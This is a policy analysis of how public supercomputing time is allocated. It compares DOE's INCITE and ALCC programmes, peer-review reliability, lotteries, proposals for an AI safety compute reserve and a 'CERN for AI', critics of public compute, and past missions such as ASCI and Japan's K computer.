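ALCC gives the department much more influence. Its awards are "primarily focused on Office of Science priority areas and administration priorities", according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. Outside experts and the department's own programme managers review the proposals. A working group of programme managers and computing officials then chooses among them using the reviewers' comments and "agency/office priorities", according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. Applicants do not need funding from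 the department, but they must have some funding and name a programme manager or sponsor. A proposal without input from the sponsoring programme "will not be competitive", so an official's lack of interest can prevent a project from being chosen even if reviewers rate it highly.

Because the test refers to administration priorities, it can also change with the president without any change to the rules. In 2020 reviewers began with a project's relevance to the department's mission. The DOE Office of Science's *2020 ALCC Review Questions* listed energy security, environmental quality and renewable energy among the parts of that mission. A fusion project would probably do well under any recent administration, but a climate modeller might reasonably worry that the next administration would rate their work lower.

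ALCC distributes large amounts of computing time. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for the year from July 2026 offered an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier, a little over half of what INCITE awarded there for 2026, and 16 million on Aurora. In the previous round, the Department of Energy (2025) gave more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, on subjects from fusion to cancer imaging. ALCC takes back some unused hours in November and March and gives them to other projects.

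NERSC mostly serves the department's own science programmes. According to NERSC, department programme managers awarded 80% of its time as of November 2025, while 10% went through ALCC and 10% through the director's reserve. Researchers without Office of Science funding can apply, but they must show that their work interests one of its programmes. Newcomers can get up to 250 node-hours on ordinary processors to try the system. This is a mild form of mission steering, because the missions are broad, long-established sciences such as nuclear physics, and the managers know their fields.

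### How stable the rules have been

INCITE has given researchers a good deal of protection from politics. Its presentations cite the DOE High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004 as the basis for competitive, merit-reviewed access, and the programme has continued under four presidents. Awards can last up to three years. Teams must apply for renewal each year, but reviewers look mainly at whether they have met their milestones and kept to the original plan. For 2026, INCITE renewed 19 of the 20 projects that applied. By contrast, an AIRR award lasts a year at most, and officials can pause it for a higher-priority project.

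The department has been less steady about how much time INCITE gets. In 2008 or earlier, the DOE Office of Science planned to give the programme at least 80% of the hours on its leading machines. By March 2009, when the DOE Office of Science (2009) presented ALCC to its advisers, the figure was 60% to 85%. Today's "up to 60%" is a ceiling, so the department could cut the share without breaking its own rule. Its other commitments are growing in number. One is the Genesis Mission, whose first-year cohort reached 297 projects in October 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

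### The 2026 and 2027 rounds of INCITE

INCITE (2025) announced awards to 75 projects for 2026, totaling about 69 million node-hours. The 143 proposals had requested more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and Argonne's smaller Polaris machine. The 2025 round had supported 81 projects, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects*.

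Some of the winning projects would be hard to fit into a themed call. Brant Robertson, an astrophysicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, won 470,000 node-hours on Frontier to study the thin gas between galaxies. Gaute Hagen's team at Oak Ridge won 1 million node-hours on Frontier, 1.2 million on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris to calculate the structure and reactions of atomic nuclei, according to INCITE's award summaries (2026).

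Subjects that governments often choose as missions also did well in open competition. The fusion company Type One Energy received 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier, and a group at Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory received 1 million on Aurora for AI that predicts conditions inside a fusion device. Fusion projects can evidently win time on public machines without a dedicated call. Such a call might still attract proposals that nobody would otherwise have written, as Mazzucato's argument for missions would predict.

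INCITE accepted 46% of new proposals, well above the quarter to a third that it describes as the historical norm, but it still turned away many good ones. Berrill and colleagues count 142 proposals in all and report that reviewers rated 88% of them, or about 125, meritorious. If all 75 winners were in that group, about 50 meritorious proposals got no computing time.

INCITE also commits 10% of its hours to researchers who are within ten years of their doctorate and have never led an INCITE project. Reviewers judge their proposals on merit alone, and the awards committee then considers the good ones separately. This early-career track received 16% of the hours for 2026. INCITE announced 14 awards in the track, while Berrill and colleagues counted 13.

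Early-career applicants were still less likely to succeed. Reviewers rated 89% of their proposals in the upper or middle band of merit, but only 13 of 37 (35%) won time, compared with 62 of the other 105 (59%). Renewals explain part of the gap. If none of the early-career applications was a renewal, the success rate for everyone else's new proposals was about 51%. The centres' technical assessments may explain some of the rest, since early-career researchers are less likely to have software that already runs well on such a machine.

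For 2027, INCITE has dropped Polaris and moved the start of awards from January to 1 February. Most awards on the two remaining machines should fall between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. Awards on Polaris were much smaller, with a median of 150,000, and INCITE had preferred it for time-sensitive and data-heavy projects. Applicants must now state whether they need special services such as near-real-time computing.

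### What reviewers can tell apart

A programme that accepts 75 of 125 good proposals needs reviewers who can rank good work reliably. Studies of research grants suggest they can do so only roughly. For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had a second set of reviewers assess 150 proposals that the NSF had already judged. The NSF had funded about half of them. The new ratings would have reversed about a quarter of its decisions, compared with half for a coin toss.

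Elizabeth Pier and colleagues got a bleaker result in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018). They had 43 reviewers assess a set of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two ratings of the same application were, on average, no closer than two ratings of different ones. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals and had few real differences to detect. INCITE's panels face much the same difficulty, because they also choose among mostly good proposals.

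Adding reviewers makes the average rating more reliable, but slowly. Let r be the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between proposals. The average of k independent ratings then has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.2, the average reaches 0.43 with INCITE's three assigned reviewers and 0.56 with the five applicants who read an AIRR proposal. Reaching 0.8 would take 16 reviewers. Panel discussion does not easily solve this problem, because members who talk to each other may converge on a view that another panel would not share.

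Reviewers may also mark down new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 142 researchers to review 150 medical research proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals and to those closest to their own expertise. For decades, chemists rejected Polanyi's own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He still defended scientific orthodoxy, because he thought science would fill up with nonsense without it.

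The case for open competition assumes that nobody can foresee where discoveries will come from, but if so, a review panel cannot say much about the likelihood of a high-impact advance. Defenders can reply that reviewers only need to recognise an important question and a capable team, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after they allowed for the applicant's record. But when Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants with the best fifth of scores, they found that the scores were a poor guide to which would be most productive. Reviewers therefore seem able to weed out weak proposals but not to rank strong ones.

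That pattern is the best argument for a lottery. *Research Funding: The Case for a Modified Lottery* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) proposed that reviewers decide which proposals deserve support and that the winners be drawn from those at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013, and AIRR uses a limited version. If INCITE drew 75 winners from 125 good proposals, each would have a 60% chance, whether the panel thought the idea odd or safe. But a full lottery would ignore whatever the panels know about which proposals are best. INCITE could instead accept, say, the top 30 outright and draw the remaining 45 from the other 95.

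A lottery would also help computing programmes find out what their machine time achieved, which few can do at present. Winners and losers of a fair draw are alike on average, so any later difference in their results would be due to the award.

None of these weaknesses gives mission steering much of an advantage. Fusion experts disagree about fusion proposals whether or not a minister chose the theme, and applicants who review outside their own discipline may well be less reliable than INCITE's panels. A programme director who picks projects alone avoids the disagreement only because nobody else is consulted. All of this evidence concerns grants of money, mostly in medicine. Reviewers of computing proposals also see performance measurements, which are more objective than most of the contents of a grant application, but these show whether a program runs efficiently, not whether its results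 will matter.

### INCITE's preference for very large jobs

The performance measurements required of applicants prompt a complaint particular to supercomputing, that teams whose software already runs at scale start well ahead. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* requires direct evidence of how an applicant's program performs as processors are added. The data should come from the program the applicant intends to use and, ideally, from the applicant's own tests. A team that has used Frontier before will already have such data.

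An early advantage of this kind can last. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly missed it. The two groups had almost the same scores, but the winners gathered more than twice as much research money over the next eight years.

INCITE has a fair reason for its demand, since software that leaves half the chips idle wastes half of an award worth several million dollars. Newcomers can ask the centre directors for a small amount of time to adapt and test their software before they apply. Each winning project gets help from a specialist on the centre's staff, who typically looks after four or five projects. These measures reduce newcomers' disadvantage but do not remove it, because a group needs skilled programmers to use the test time.

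The demand for scale goes well beyond test data. INCITE expects a typical project to use around 20% or more of a major machine resource, such as processors, memory or network, or to need hardware unavailable elsewhere. A fifth of Frontier's 9,856 nodes is about 1,970, with some 15,800 GPUs as programmers count them. That is nearly three times as many as Isambard-AI has, though Isambard's are newer and faster. A project running continuously on that many nodes would use up the average 2026 Frontier award in about two and a half weeks.

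These terms suit some sciences much better than others. Simulations of plasma, turbulence or colliding galaxies can make good use of thousands of nodes. Many other projects consist of small, separate runs, which INCITE accepts only if the team needs the results quickly and has software to manage the runs together. Security rules exclude personally identifiable information, which makes some medical and social research difficult or impossible. INCITE reserves a share for its early-career track, much as AIRR does for government bodies, though far more researchers can compete for INCITE's share.

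INCITE therefore also steers research, by scale and technique instead of by subject. A department that chooses to buy a few enormous machines favours the sciences that can use them, before any panel meets. INCITE's defenders can say that its selection follows from the hardware, since it would be foolish to fill Frontier with jobs that a cheaper machine could run.

Project size also determines how open the competition is. INCITE suggests that teams asking for less than a fifth of its average award may be better off applying to ALCC or to the centre directors, unless they can make a strong case for needing such a machine. On the 2026 figures for Frontier, that threshold is about 165,000 node-hours. A machine-learning group that wants to run several thousand modest experiments on how models fail will probably have to persuade a programme manager or a laboratory director that the work is a priority,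 even if its science is as good as the astrophysicist's.

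## The cases for a safety reserve and for doubting public compute

Research on the risks of advanced AI has to compete for computing time under both mission steering and open competition. Ministers may not choose it as a mission, and reviewers may prefer other work. Some researchers therefore want public machines to reserve a share of their time for safety and other research in the public interest. Some critics doubt that governments should buy the machines at all.

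### Why safety might need its own hours

The argument for a reserve starts from a market failure. If a company finds a way to stop AI models from deceiving people, its rivals and the public benefit too, so each company has a reason to let others pay for the research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called AI safety a public good that may be underfunded by default.

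In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues applied this reasoning to national computing programmes. They wanted public compute to support work that industry neglects: scrutiny of large models, safety and security, exploratory research with uncertain results, and open models for problems that offer little profit, such as neglected tropical diseases. Dakota Cary of Georgetown University gave similar advice on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that matches researchers with public and donated compute. Cary wanted NAIRR to support research with or without commercial uses.

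Companies pay for some safety research because an unreliable model is hard to sell. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes reliable AI as an unmet market need. The case for a reserve is therefore stronger for work that has no customer, such as checking what companies claim about their own models. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that governments give academics computing credits, or build machines for them, so that people with no financial stake could check these claims.

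Advocates also argue that some of this work needs large machines. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic laboratories' share of the models using the most compute for their time fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. But academics may do less large-scale work partly by choice. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that academic research is more varied and often needs less compute.

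Much safety research is cheap. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, probably used less than $100 of compute. Training PaLM, a Google model from 2022, cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an API, which lets them send it questions without having a copy of it. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but Ho and colleagues thought it might not require the newest model.

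Costs rise quickly when researchers have to train models themselves. Some safety methods, such as closer monitoring, also need a lot of compute while a model is in use, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A safety reserve would therefore need to offer awards of very different sizes.

Advocates have less evidence for their claim that general calls favour capability, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. The claim is plausible, because an applicant can more easily promise to build a better model than to discover that an existing one is unsafe. None of the six priority areas in AIRR's 2026 call mentions AI safety. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues complained that the review which recommended AIRR gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no recommendations. Ministers have since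 guaranteed computing time to AISI. None of this shows that reviewers mark down safety proposals, and a study of rejected applications would be a better test.

### How large a share, and who gives up the hours

Most advocates ask for priority rather than a fixed percentage. In evidence to the British government titled *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance experts asked for more academic compute, especially for safety, security and beneficial applications.

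The percentages come mainly from proposals about private compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to controlling superhuman AI, over four years. The next year, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that American law require leading companies to devote about 5% of their compute to safety at first, and perhaps 25% later.

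On Isambard-AI, a 5% reserve would be at most 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 47 of the smallest awards in the 2026 open access call. A 25% reserve would be 11.9 million, more than the total available in that call.

Other users would have to give up these hours. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a similar choice inside a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. In the model, the speed of capability research is proportional to xᵉ, where x is capability research's share of compute and e is 0.5 in the main scenario. Halving x therefore slows progress to about 71% of its previous speed.

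Moving compute from customers to safety keeps new capabilities on schedule but reduces the service customers get. If the compute comes from capability research instead, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers and using it early for safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the result illustrates the trade-off and is not a forecast.

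A public machine has scientists instead of paying customers, but Gan's findings on timing are still relevant. In the model, early safety research is worth more because it protects for longer. This counts against the AI Futures Project's slow start, although starting slowly would let regulators learn to enforce the rule while the share was small enough that misuse by companies would do little harm. Gan also found that committing to a constant rule in advance had little downside, unless safety research advanced capability.

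### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Some researchers want countries to build a laboratory together. They often compare it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded after the Second World War because no one country among them could match the superpowers. The proposals differ greatly on the laboratory's purpose.

Ho and colleagues came closest to proposing an international safety reserve. Their "AI Safety Project" would recruit leading experts and give them compute, engineers and access to companies' models for safety research. They worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most needed them, so they suggested joint appointments. Companies might also refuse to share models that the project's staff could copy, so they proposed restricting membership and limiting what each researcher could see. They left open whether the project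 would be the best way to make progress.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training above a set amount of compute and make cloud companies block it. MAGIC would first try to match existing models with designs it could prove safe, and would stop if it failed. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal. The proposal did not address the hardest part, which is whether governments would agree to the ban.

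Two plans from 2025 would build powerful general models without banning anyone else's. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposed a European institution for trustworthy AI, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. It would study interpretability and reliability but also build advanced systems, applications and hardware. Its programme directors would have wide freedom, much as Clifford wanted for AIRR. Abecassis and colleagues proposed a partnership of middle powers, so they would not depend on American or Chinese models. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries can save by sharing the cost.

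In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) proposed public AI systems for academic science, with free basic access for researchers and larger awards by application. The proposal came after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a model that outsiders could not use.

| Proposal | Purpose of its compute | What it would forbid or restrict |
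|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety research only | Wide access to companies' models |
| MAGIC | Advanced AI that is safe by design | All other training above a compute limit |
| European CERN for AI | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Sensitive technology, through tiers of membership |
| Middle-power partnership | Leading general models for its members | Reliance on foreign compute, as far as possible |
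| CERN for AI-assisted science | Academic research | Reuse of researchers' unpublished work |

Someone who wants a safety reserve could easily oppose some of these plans. A new laboratory that builds leading models might develop safer methods for others to copy, but it would also add a competitor to the race. MAGIC avoids this problem with its ban, but the ban would do little without the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the two countries together have about 90% of the world's AI compute.

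Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, thought the main obstacle to the idea was the lack of a detailed proposal that fitted the interests of companies and governments. The European Commission has compared its own AI infrastructure plans to CERN, but an article in Science|Business objected that the plans fall far short of CERN, which governments founded by binding treaty.

### Objections to a reserve

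A safety reserve is itself a mission, because somebody names a goal and sets aside computing hours for it. Advocates can accept this and still argue that market failure is a better reason to choose a subject than existing national strength, which UKRI used to pick its priority fields. But companies will not pay for research on the gas between galaxies either, so market failure alone doesn't put safety ahead of astrophysics. Advocates also have to argue that AI could do severe harm soon, and people who think this unlikely will see little reason for a reserve.

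Safety research is also hard to define. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix safety with capability, and companies to know much more than regulators about which is which. It would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used that compute to improve its products would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

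This rule would be fairly easy to apply to public machines, since the US Department of Energy already gives free computing time to scientists who intend to publish. But researchers might avoid experiments on the most relevant systems if they had to reveal how those systems worked. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, and AISI would probably need many such exceptions to test companies' models.

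Some safety research also makes models more capable, and publishing it does not solve that problem. MAGIC's researchers might, for example, learn to get the same performance from a smaller model. Anyone who applied the method to the largest models could make them much more powerful, so Hausenloy and colleagues wanted such research vetted before it was shared, even with member states. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also warned that joint safety research could spread technology with dangerous uses and discourage leading companies from doing their own.

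Heim and Anderljung proposed a compromise in which larger awards would bring stricter review of a project's risks. This would suit a safety reserve because it would focus scrutiny on projects that train large models rather than on tests that need little compute. It would not catch every danger because, as they acknowledged, a system's uses are hard to predict, and someone could use a drug discovery tool to design toxic substances.

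A reserve that offered only GPU-hours would also be of limited use to researchers who cannot get access to the models they want to study. Whittlestone and colleagues thought that access to companies' models might support public scrutiny more directly than a national computer would, and wanted AIRR to provide both. Heim and Anderljung suggested letting researchers spend their NAIRR compute budgets on models that companies host.

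### Whether public machines are worth buying

Many sceptics think public machines are too small to matter at the frontier of AI. *Compute for Good* concluded that EuroHPC's supercomputers were unlikely to help European companies train leading models, because the machines would fall short of what the top technology companies had, industry would get only a share of the computing time, and Europe's best-known AI companies already had substantial compute. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a British company that makes AI video software, told CEPA, an American think tank, that users of these supercomputers "hit the ceiling quickly" and still end up relying on American cloud companies.

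Chips also age quickly. The European Union plans several "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 GPUs each. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* projected that they would open in 2028 at the earliest, by which time hardware ordered early could be outdated. Governments can reduce this risk by buying in stages, as Britain may do with its next machine, but they rarely buy as fast as cloud companies do.

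Other critics worry that the gigafactories will be too large. Science|Business described three reports, including one from the European Parliament's research service, that questioned whether there would be enough demand. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* recommended that bidders estimate their workloads, list committed users and explain what they would offer that commercial clouds did not.

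Both complaints can be right, because a data centre may be too small to compete with the leading American companies and still have more chips than its likely customers need. Koukoulopoulos notes that the Commission has gone ahead with a call for up to seven gigafactories, backed by up to €10 billion of public money.

### Critics of corporate power

Some opponents of public compute think it strengthens the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. The American research groups AI Now Institute and Data & Society responded to the government's plans for NAIRR in *Democratize AI?* (2021). They argued that shared computing infrastructure would subsidise the technology giants that controlled it, and wanted the government to pause the launch, as FedScoop reported in *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still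 sceptical when the pilot began, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

The Center for Data Innovation (2022), a think tank, replied that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had only about 10% of the market for high-performance and AI computing. That figure depends on how broadly one defines the market, and it predates the current AI boom. A better reply is that governments can own machines instead of renting cloud time. But they would still have to buy chips from a few dominant suppliers, so owning machines changes which companies benefit.

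Critics of corporate power tend to want firmer government action. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which supports a role for public compute, advises governments to consider conditions on access and separate measures against market concentration. An article in Social Europe proposed attaching public-interest conditions to public finance for AI infrastructure and having developers help pay for the electricity grid they need.

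### Critics of state spending

Free-market critics want the government to do less. Stanford researchers, writing in The Hill, described opponents of a national research cloud who wanted academics to rely entirely on cloud credits from private companies. Credits let researchers start at once, often on newer chips, and leave the government with no old machine to replace. But they also send more business to the cloud companies, as AI Now feared. Free-market critics and AI Now could therefore work together to stop a public machine while disagreeing about the alternative.

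Credits can be expensive for heavy users. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, government computers in continuous use cost about a seventh as much as subsidised commercial credits. If a public machine costs the same each year however much people use it, owning it is cheaper than renting when researchers need more than a seventh of its hours, or about 14%. Busy public machines easily exceed that threshold. However, cloud prices have changed since Stanford made the comparison, and if renting all the machine's hours cost only twice as much as owning it, the threshold would be 50%.

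Grants are more flexible than machine time because a team can spend them on salaries. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which problems in AI reliability and security would improve substantially with $10 million over two years. That sum is modest for a government, equivalent to a few average INCITE awards. The survey also proposed larger grants for important problems that would take longer to solve, such as the security of AI supply chains. A safety team short of staff would gain more from such a grant than from a reserved share of Isambard-AI.

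Regulation could redirect far more compute than any public reserve, because companies own about 80% of AI supercomputing. If every company had to devote 5% of its compute to safety, safety would get 4% of all AI supercomputing, which is more than a quarter of what the public sector owns. A 25% rule would yield 20%, more than the public sector's entire share. The AI Futures Project's rule would apply only to leading companies, so it would yield less. IFP, an American think tank, proposes waiting until automated AI research crosses a risk threshold and then giving companies incentives to move resources to safety or to wider use of AI.

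Research on a company's own compute is a poor substitute for independent checking, because the company would normally choose what to study. The AI Futures Project's proposal partly addresses this by letting companies donate the compute to outside nonprofits.

### Research that no company will pay for

Defenders of public compute reply that it supports research with little commercial value. Stanford researchers warned that the gap between universities and companies could prevent research on questions without a ready commercial use (Tech Brew, 2025). The NAIRR Task Force (2023), which Congress set up to plan the programme, expected wider access to produce ideas "that would not otherwise materialize", and listed AI safety and auditing among the fields that could benefit. *Compute for Good* also recommended using Europe's public machines for neglected areas, although it questioned training leading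 models on them.

A biologist may get a great deal from a model that is nowhere close to a leading chatbot. Academics used Oak Ridge's supercomputers to train ProtT5-XXL on protein data, with less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model. This example is a good answer to critics who say public supercomputers are too small.

The reply is weaker against cloud credits, which could pay for the same neglected research. Defenders of a government-owned machine must show that it is cheaper than a commercial cloud or gives researchers something the cloud will not. Koukoulopoulos emphasises confidentiality, because scientists may have to share sensitive data and unpublished ideas with an AI system, and some no longer trust companies with them. That is a good reason for public control of some systems, but it does not show how many chips a government should buy.

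### What each position predicts

The four positions imply different answers to the five disputed questions.

| Question | Mission steering | Open competition | Safety reserve | Doubts about public compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Large awards solve problems that open calls would miss | Experts find better science across all fields | Protected hours produce research that markets neglect | Grants, credits or regulation would achieve more |
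| Displacement | The work lost is worth less than the mission | Good projects outside the chosen fields disappear | Safety loses out unless it has its own share | The money would have done more elsewhere |
| Safety access | Enough, if government makes safety a priority | Good safety proposals win on merit | Too little without a reserve | Models and funding matter more than hours |
| Concentration | National firms and new teams gain strength | Merit gives newcomers a fair chance | Independent researchers can check companies | Suppliers and strong firms gain most |
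| Models trained | Models for national goals | A wide range of scientific models | Safety tools and models for neglected needs | Models well behind the commercial leaders |

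## What past computing missions delivered

A computing mission counts as a success here if it brought a result that would have come later, or not at all, without government steering. It can be compared with having no programme or, as a harder test, with giving the same machine time to open competition. In the harder test, the gain from steering is the difference between what the mission produced and what competition would have produced with the same hours. Nobody can observe what competition would have produced, so anyone judging a mission has to estimate it from similar projects, other countries or earlier trends. Nearly all the evidence on computing missions concerns the easier comparison, with no programme.

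A list of achievements leaves out the projects that failed, so it gives no success rate. Such lists also tend to credit one programme with things that several groups paid for. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) includes early funding for the use of InfiniBand, a type of network link, in supercomputers. But an industry group had designed InfiniBand for ordinary data centres, and supercomputer makers might well have adopted it a little later without the money. The same list dates El Capitan, a supercomputer, to 2023, when it was still unfinished. It reached the top of the world ranking in November 2024.

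### Simulating nuclear weapons without testing them

That list celebrates a programme that began in 1995 as the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). The United States had relied on nuclear tests to show that its weapons worked, and had carried out more than 1,000 by the time it stopped in 1992. The directors of the three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, still had to tell the president every year whether the weapons were safe and reliable. ASCI was meant to let them do so with simulations checked against old test data and smaller experiments.

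ASCI had a deadline because scientists could trust a simulation only after comparing it with real tests, and most of the people who best understood the test data would retire within ten years. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009) makes this central to its history of ASCI. If the programme had delivered the same software in 2015, few of those people would have been left to judge it.

The main target was a computer that could do 100 trillion operations a second. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set out the reasoning. A two-dimensional weapons calculation had taken up to 500 hours on a Cray supercomputer of the kind that designers once used. A three-dimensional version would be 1,000 times larger. On a machine 10,000 times as powerful it would take

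500 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 hours,

which is within the few days that DOE considered reasonable. But a fuller treatment of the physics could make the calculation another 100,000 times larger, and the same machine would then need more than 500 years. The target was therefore enough for fairly coarse three-dimensional simulations and far short of a complete one. This was sensible, since engineers could reach it and anyone could check whether they had.

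Under ASCI, the laboratories bought whole computers for weapons work instead of competing for a share of a general-purpose machine. Five university centres also used these computers for unclassified problems such as exploding stars and jet engines. By mid-2000 a Livermore machine had run the first three-dimensional simulation of an exploding primary, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. In October 2005 Livermore commissioned Purple, which met the target with more than 12,000 commercial processors. A second new machine, BlueGene/L, had more than three times Purple's peak speed.

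Livermore's best computer performed 13.7 billion operations a second when planning began, so the increase was about 7,300-fold in ten years. Doubling every 18 months, a common rule of thumb for computer chips, would have given about a hundredfold increase. ASCI does not account for the whole difference, because very fast computers were evidently possible without it, although the example here was also the product of a mission. In 2002 Japan switched on the Earth Simulator, a computer for climate and earthquake research that was about five times as fast as ASCI's best machine on the standard test.

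The case for ASCI's software is stronger, because it would not have existed without a government programme. No company had a reason to write programs that simulate an ageing American warhead, and an open scientific competition could hardly have funded secret ones.

Larzelere put the cost of the program's first decade at over $5.2 billion and wrote that more than 80% of it supported people doing research. DOE's $516 million request for 1999 included $152 million for weapons software, $70 million for new machines, and $156 million for existing computing work at the laboratories. A government that buys a large machine today and expects results from the machine alone is taking a quite different approach.

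Auditors judged the programme much more harshly than the historian did. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999) found that the estimated cost through 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion in four years. The programme had hundreds of milestones, but the milestones and their dates differed between planning documents, and most had no criteria for completion. Managers tracked total spending but could not tell which projects were over budget. DOE agreed to improve its planning but rejected a recommendation to track costs by project.

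DOE's 42 supercomputers had also stood partly idle, running at 59% of capacity on average, according to an earlier audit reported in Nextgov's *GAO* (1998). British officials later complained that computing centres cared too much about keeping machines busy. ASCI lends their complaint some support, because its results did not depend on running the machines at full capacity. Still, it is hard to believe that the laboratories needed to leave 41% of their capacity unused.

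Larzelere had helped to lead ASCI, and Livermore commissioned the history, so the conclusion that ASCI met all its major goals deserves some suspicion. Anyone can check the part about speed. In 1999 DOE wanted a machine that could do 100 trillion calculations a second by the 2004 financial year, and Purple, which met that goal, was about a year late. The final bill was close to the 1999 estimate, though that estimate covered one year fewer.

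It is much harder to tell whether the simulations are right, because nobody has compared the finished software with a new full-scale test. The moratorium lasted more than three decades, and the Department of Energy calls simulation "vital in negating the need for underground nuclear testing". But new experimental facilities, the records of old tests and good original workmanship also helped to make testing unnecessary, and the moratorium had begun three years before ASCI. The best evidence that the programme mattered is that in August 1995, near its start, President Clinton backed a complete test ban after the laboratory directors gave assurances that they could maintain the weapons by scientific means. They could not easily have given those assurances without a plan for better simulation.

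That decision is less secure than it was. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses whether he meant explosions or only missile tests, which later statements by senior officials had left unclear. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, interviewed specialists who expected full American tests to prompt tests elsewhere and help other countries catch up in nuclear knowledge. If they are right, the United States has kept a lead in that knowledge without testing. This is only indirect evidence that ASCI worked, because the lead also comes from the many tests the country did before 1992.

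### Japan's strategic fields

Japan's approach was closer to AIRR's mission calls because it divided one civilian machine between chosen fields and other users. The K computer in Kobe, which the state research institute RIKEN built with Fujitsu, cost about ¥110 billion. It reached its target of 10,000 trillion operations a second in 2011 and opened to general users the next year. The government reserved about half of the machine's time for five strategic fields: life science and drug discovery, new materials and energy, climate and disaster prevention, industrial design, and the origin of matter and the universe. About 30% went to open calls. Each strategic field had lead institutions, with money for research and for training users.

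Teams using the K computer won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, in 2011 for calculating how electrons behave in a silicon nanowire and in 2012 for simulating a trillion particles of dark matter. The calculations were impressive, but the prize rewards computing performance more than the importance of the result. A dark matter simulation is also the sort of project that wins time in open competitions such as INCITE, so it is hard to credit government direction for it.

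The five fields covered most of what scientists do with supercomputers. Dividing a machine between them resembles open competition with a quota for each discipline, so it offers little evidence about what happens when a government picks a narrow goal and leaves most fields out. K could still have supplied unusually good evidence, because strategic and general projects used the same machine in the same years. An evaluator could compare the two groups' results per hour, after adjusting for the strategic teams, which were often stronger to begin with and had more money.

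The K computer also shows that a testable target can be a poor one. Japan wanted it to be the fastest computer in the world. At a public budget hearing in 2009, the politician Renhō asked what was wrong with being second, and the project nearly lost its funding. Scientists were outraged, but it was a good question, because a climate model produces the same results on the second-fastest machine, slightly later.

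For K's successor, Fugaku, which cost about ¥130 billion, planners chose a better measure, the speed of scientific programs. They named nine priority issues, picked a program that scientists would use for each, and designed the chip and the programs together, aiming to run some of the programs up to 100 times as fast as on K. The expected gains ranged from under ten times to over a hundred, so planners could see which sciences would benefit most, which a ranking of the world's fastest computers would not have shown.

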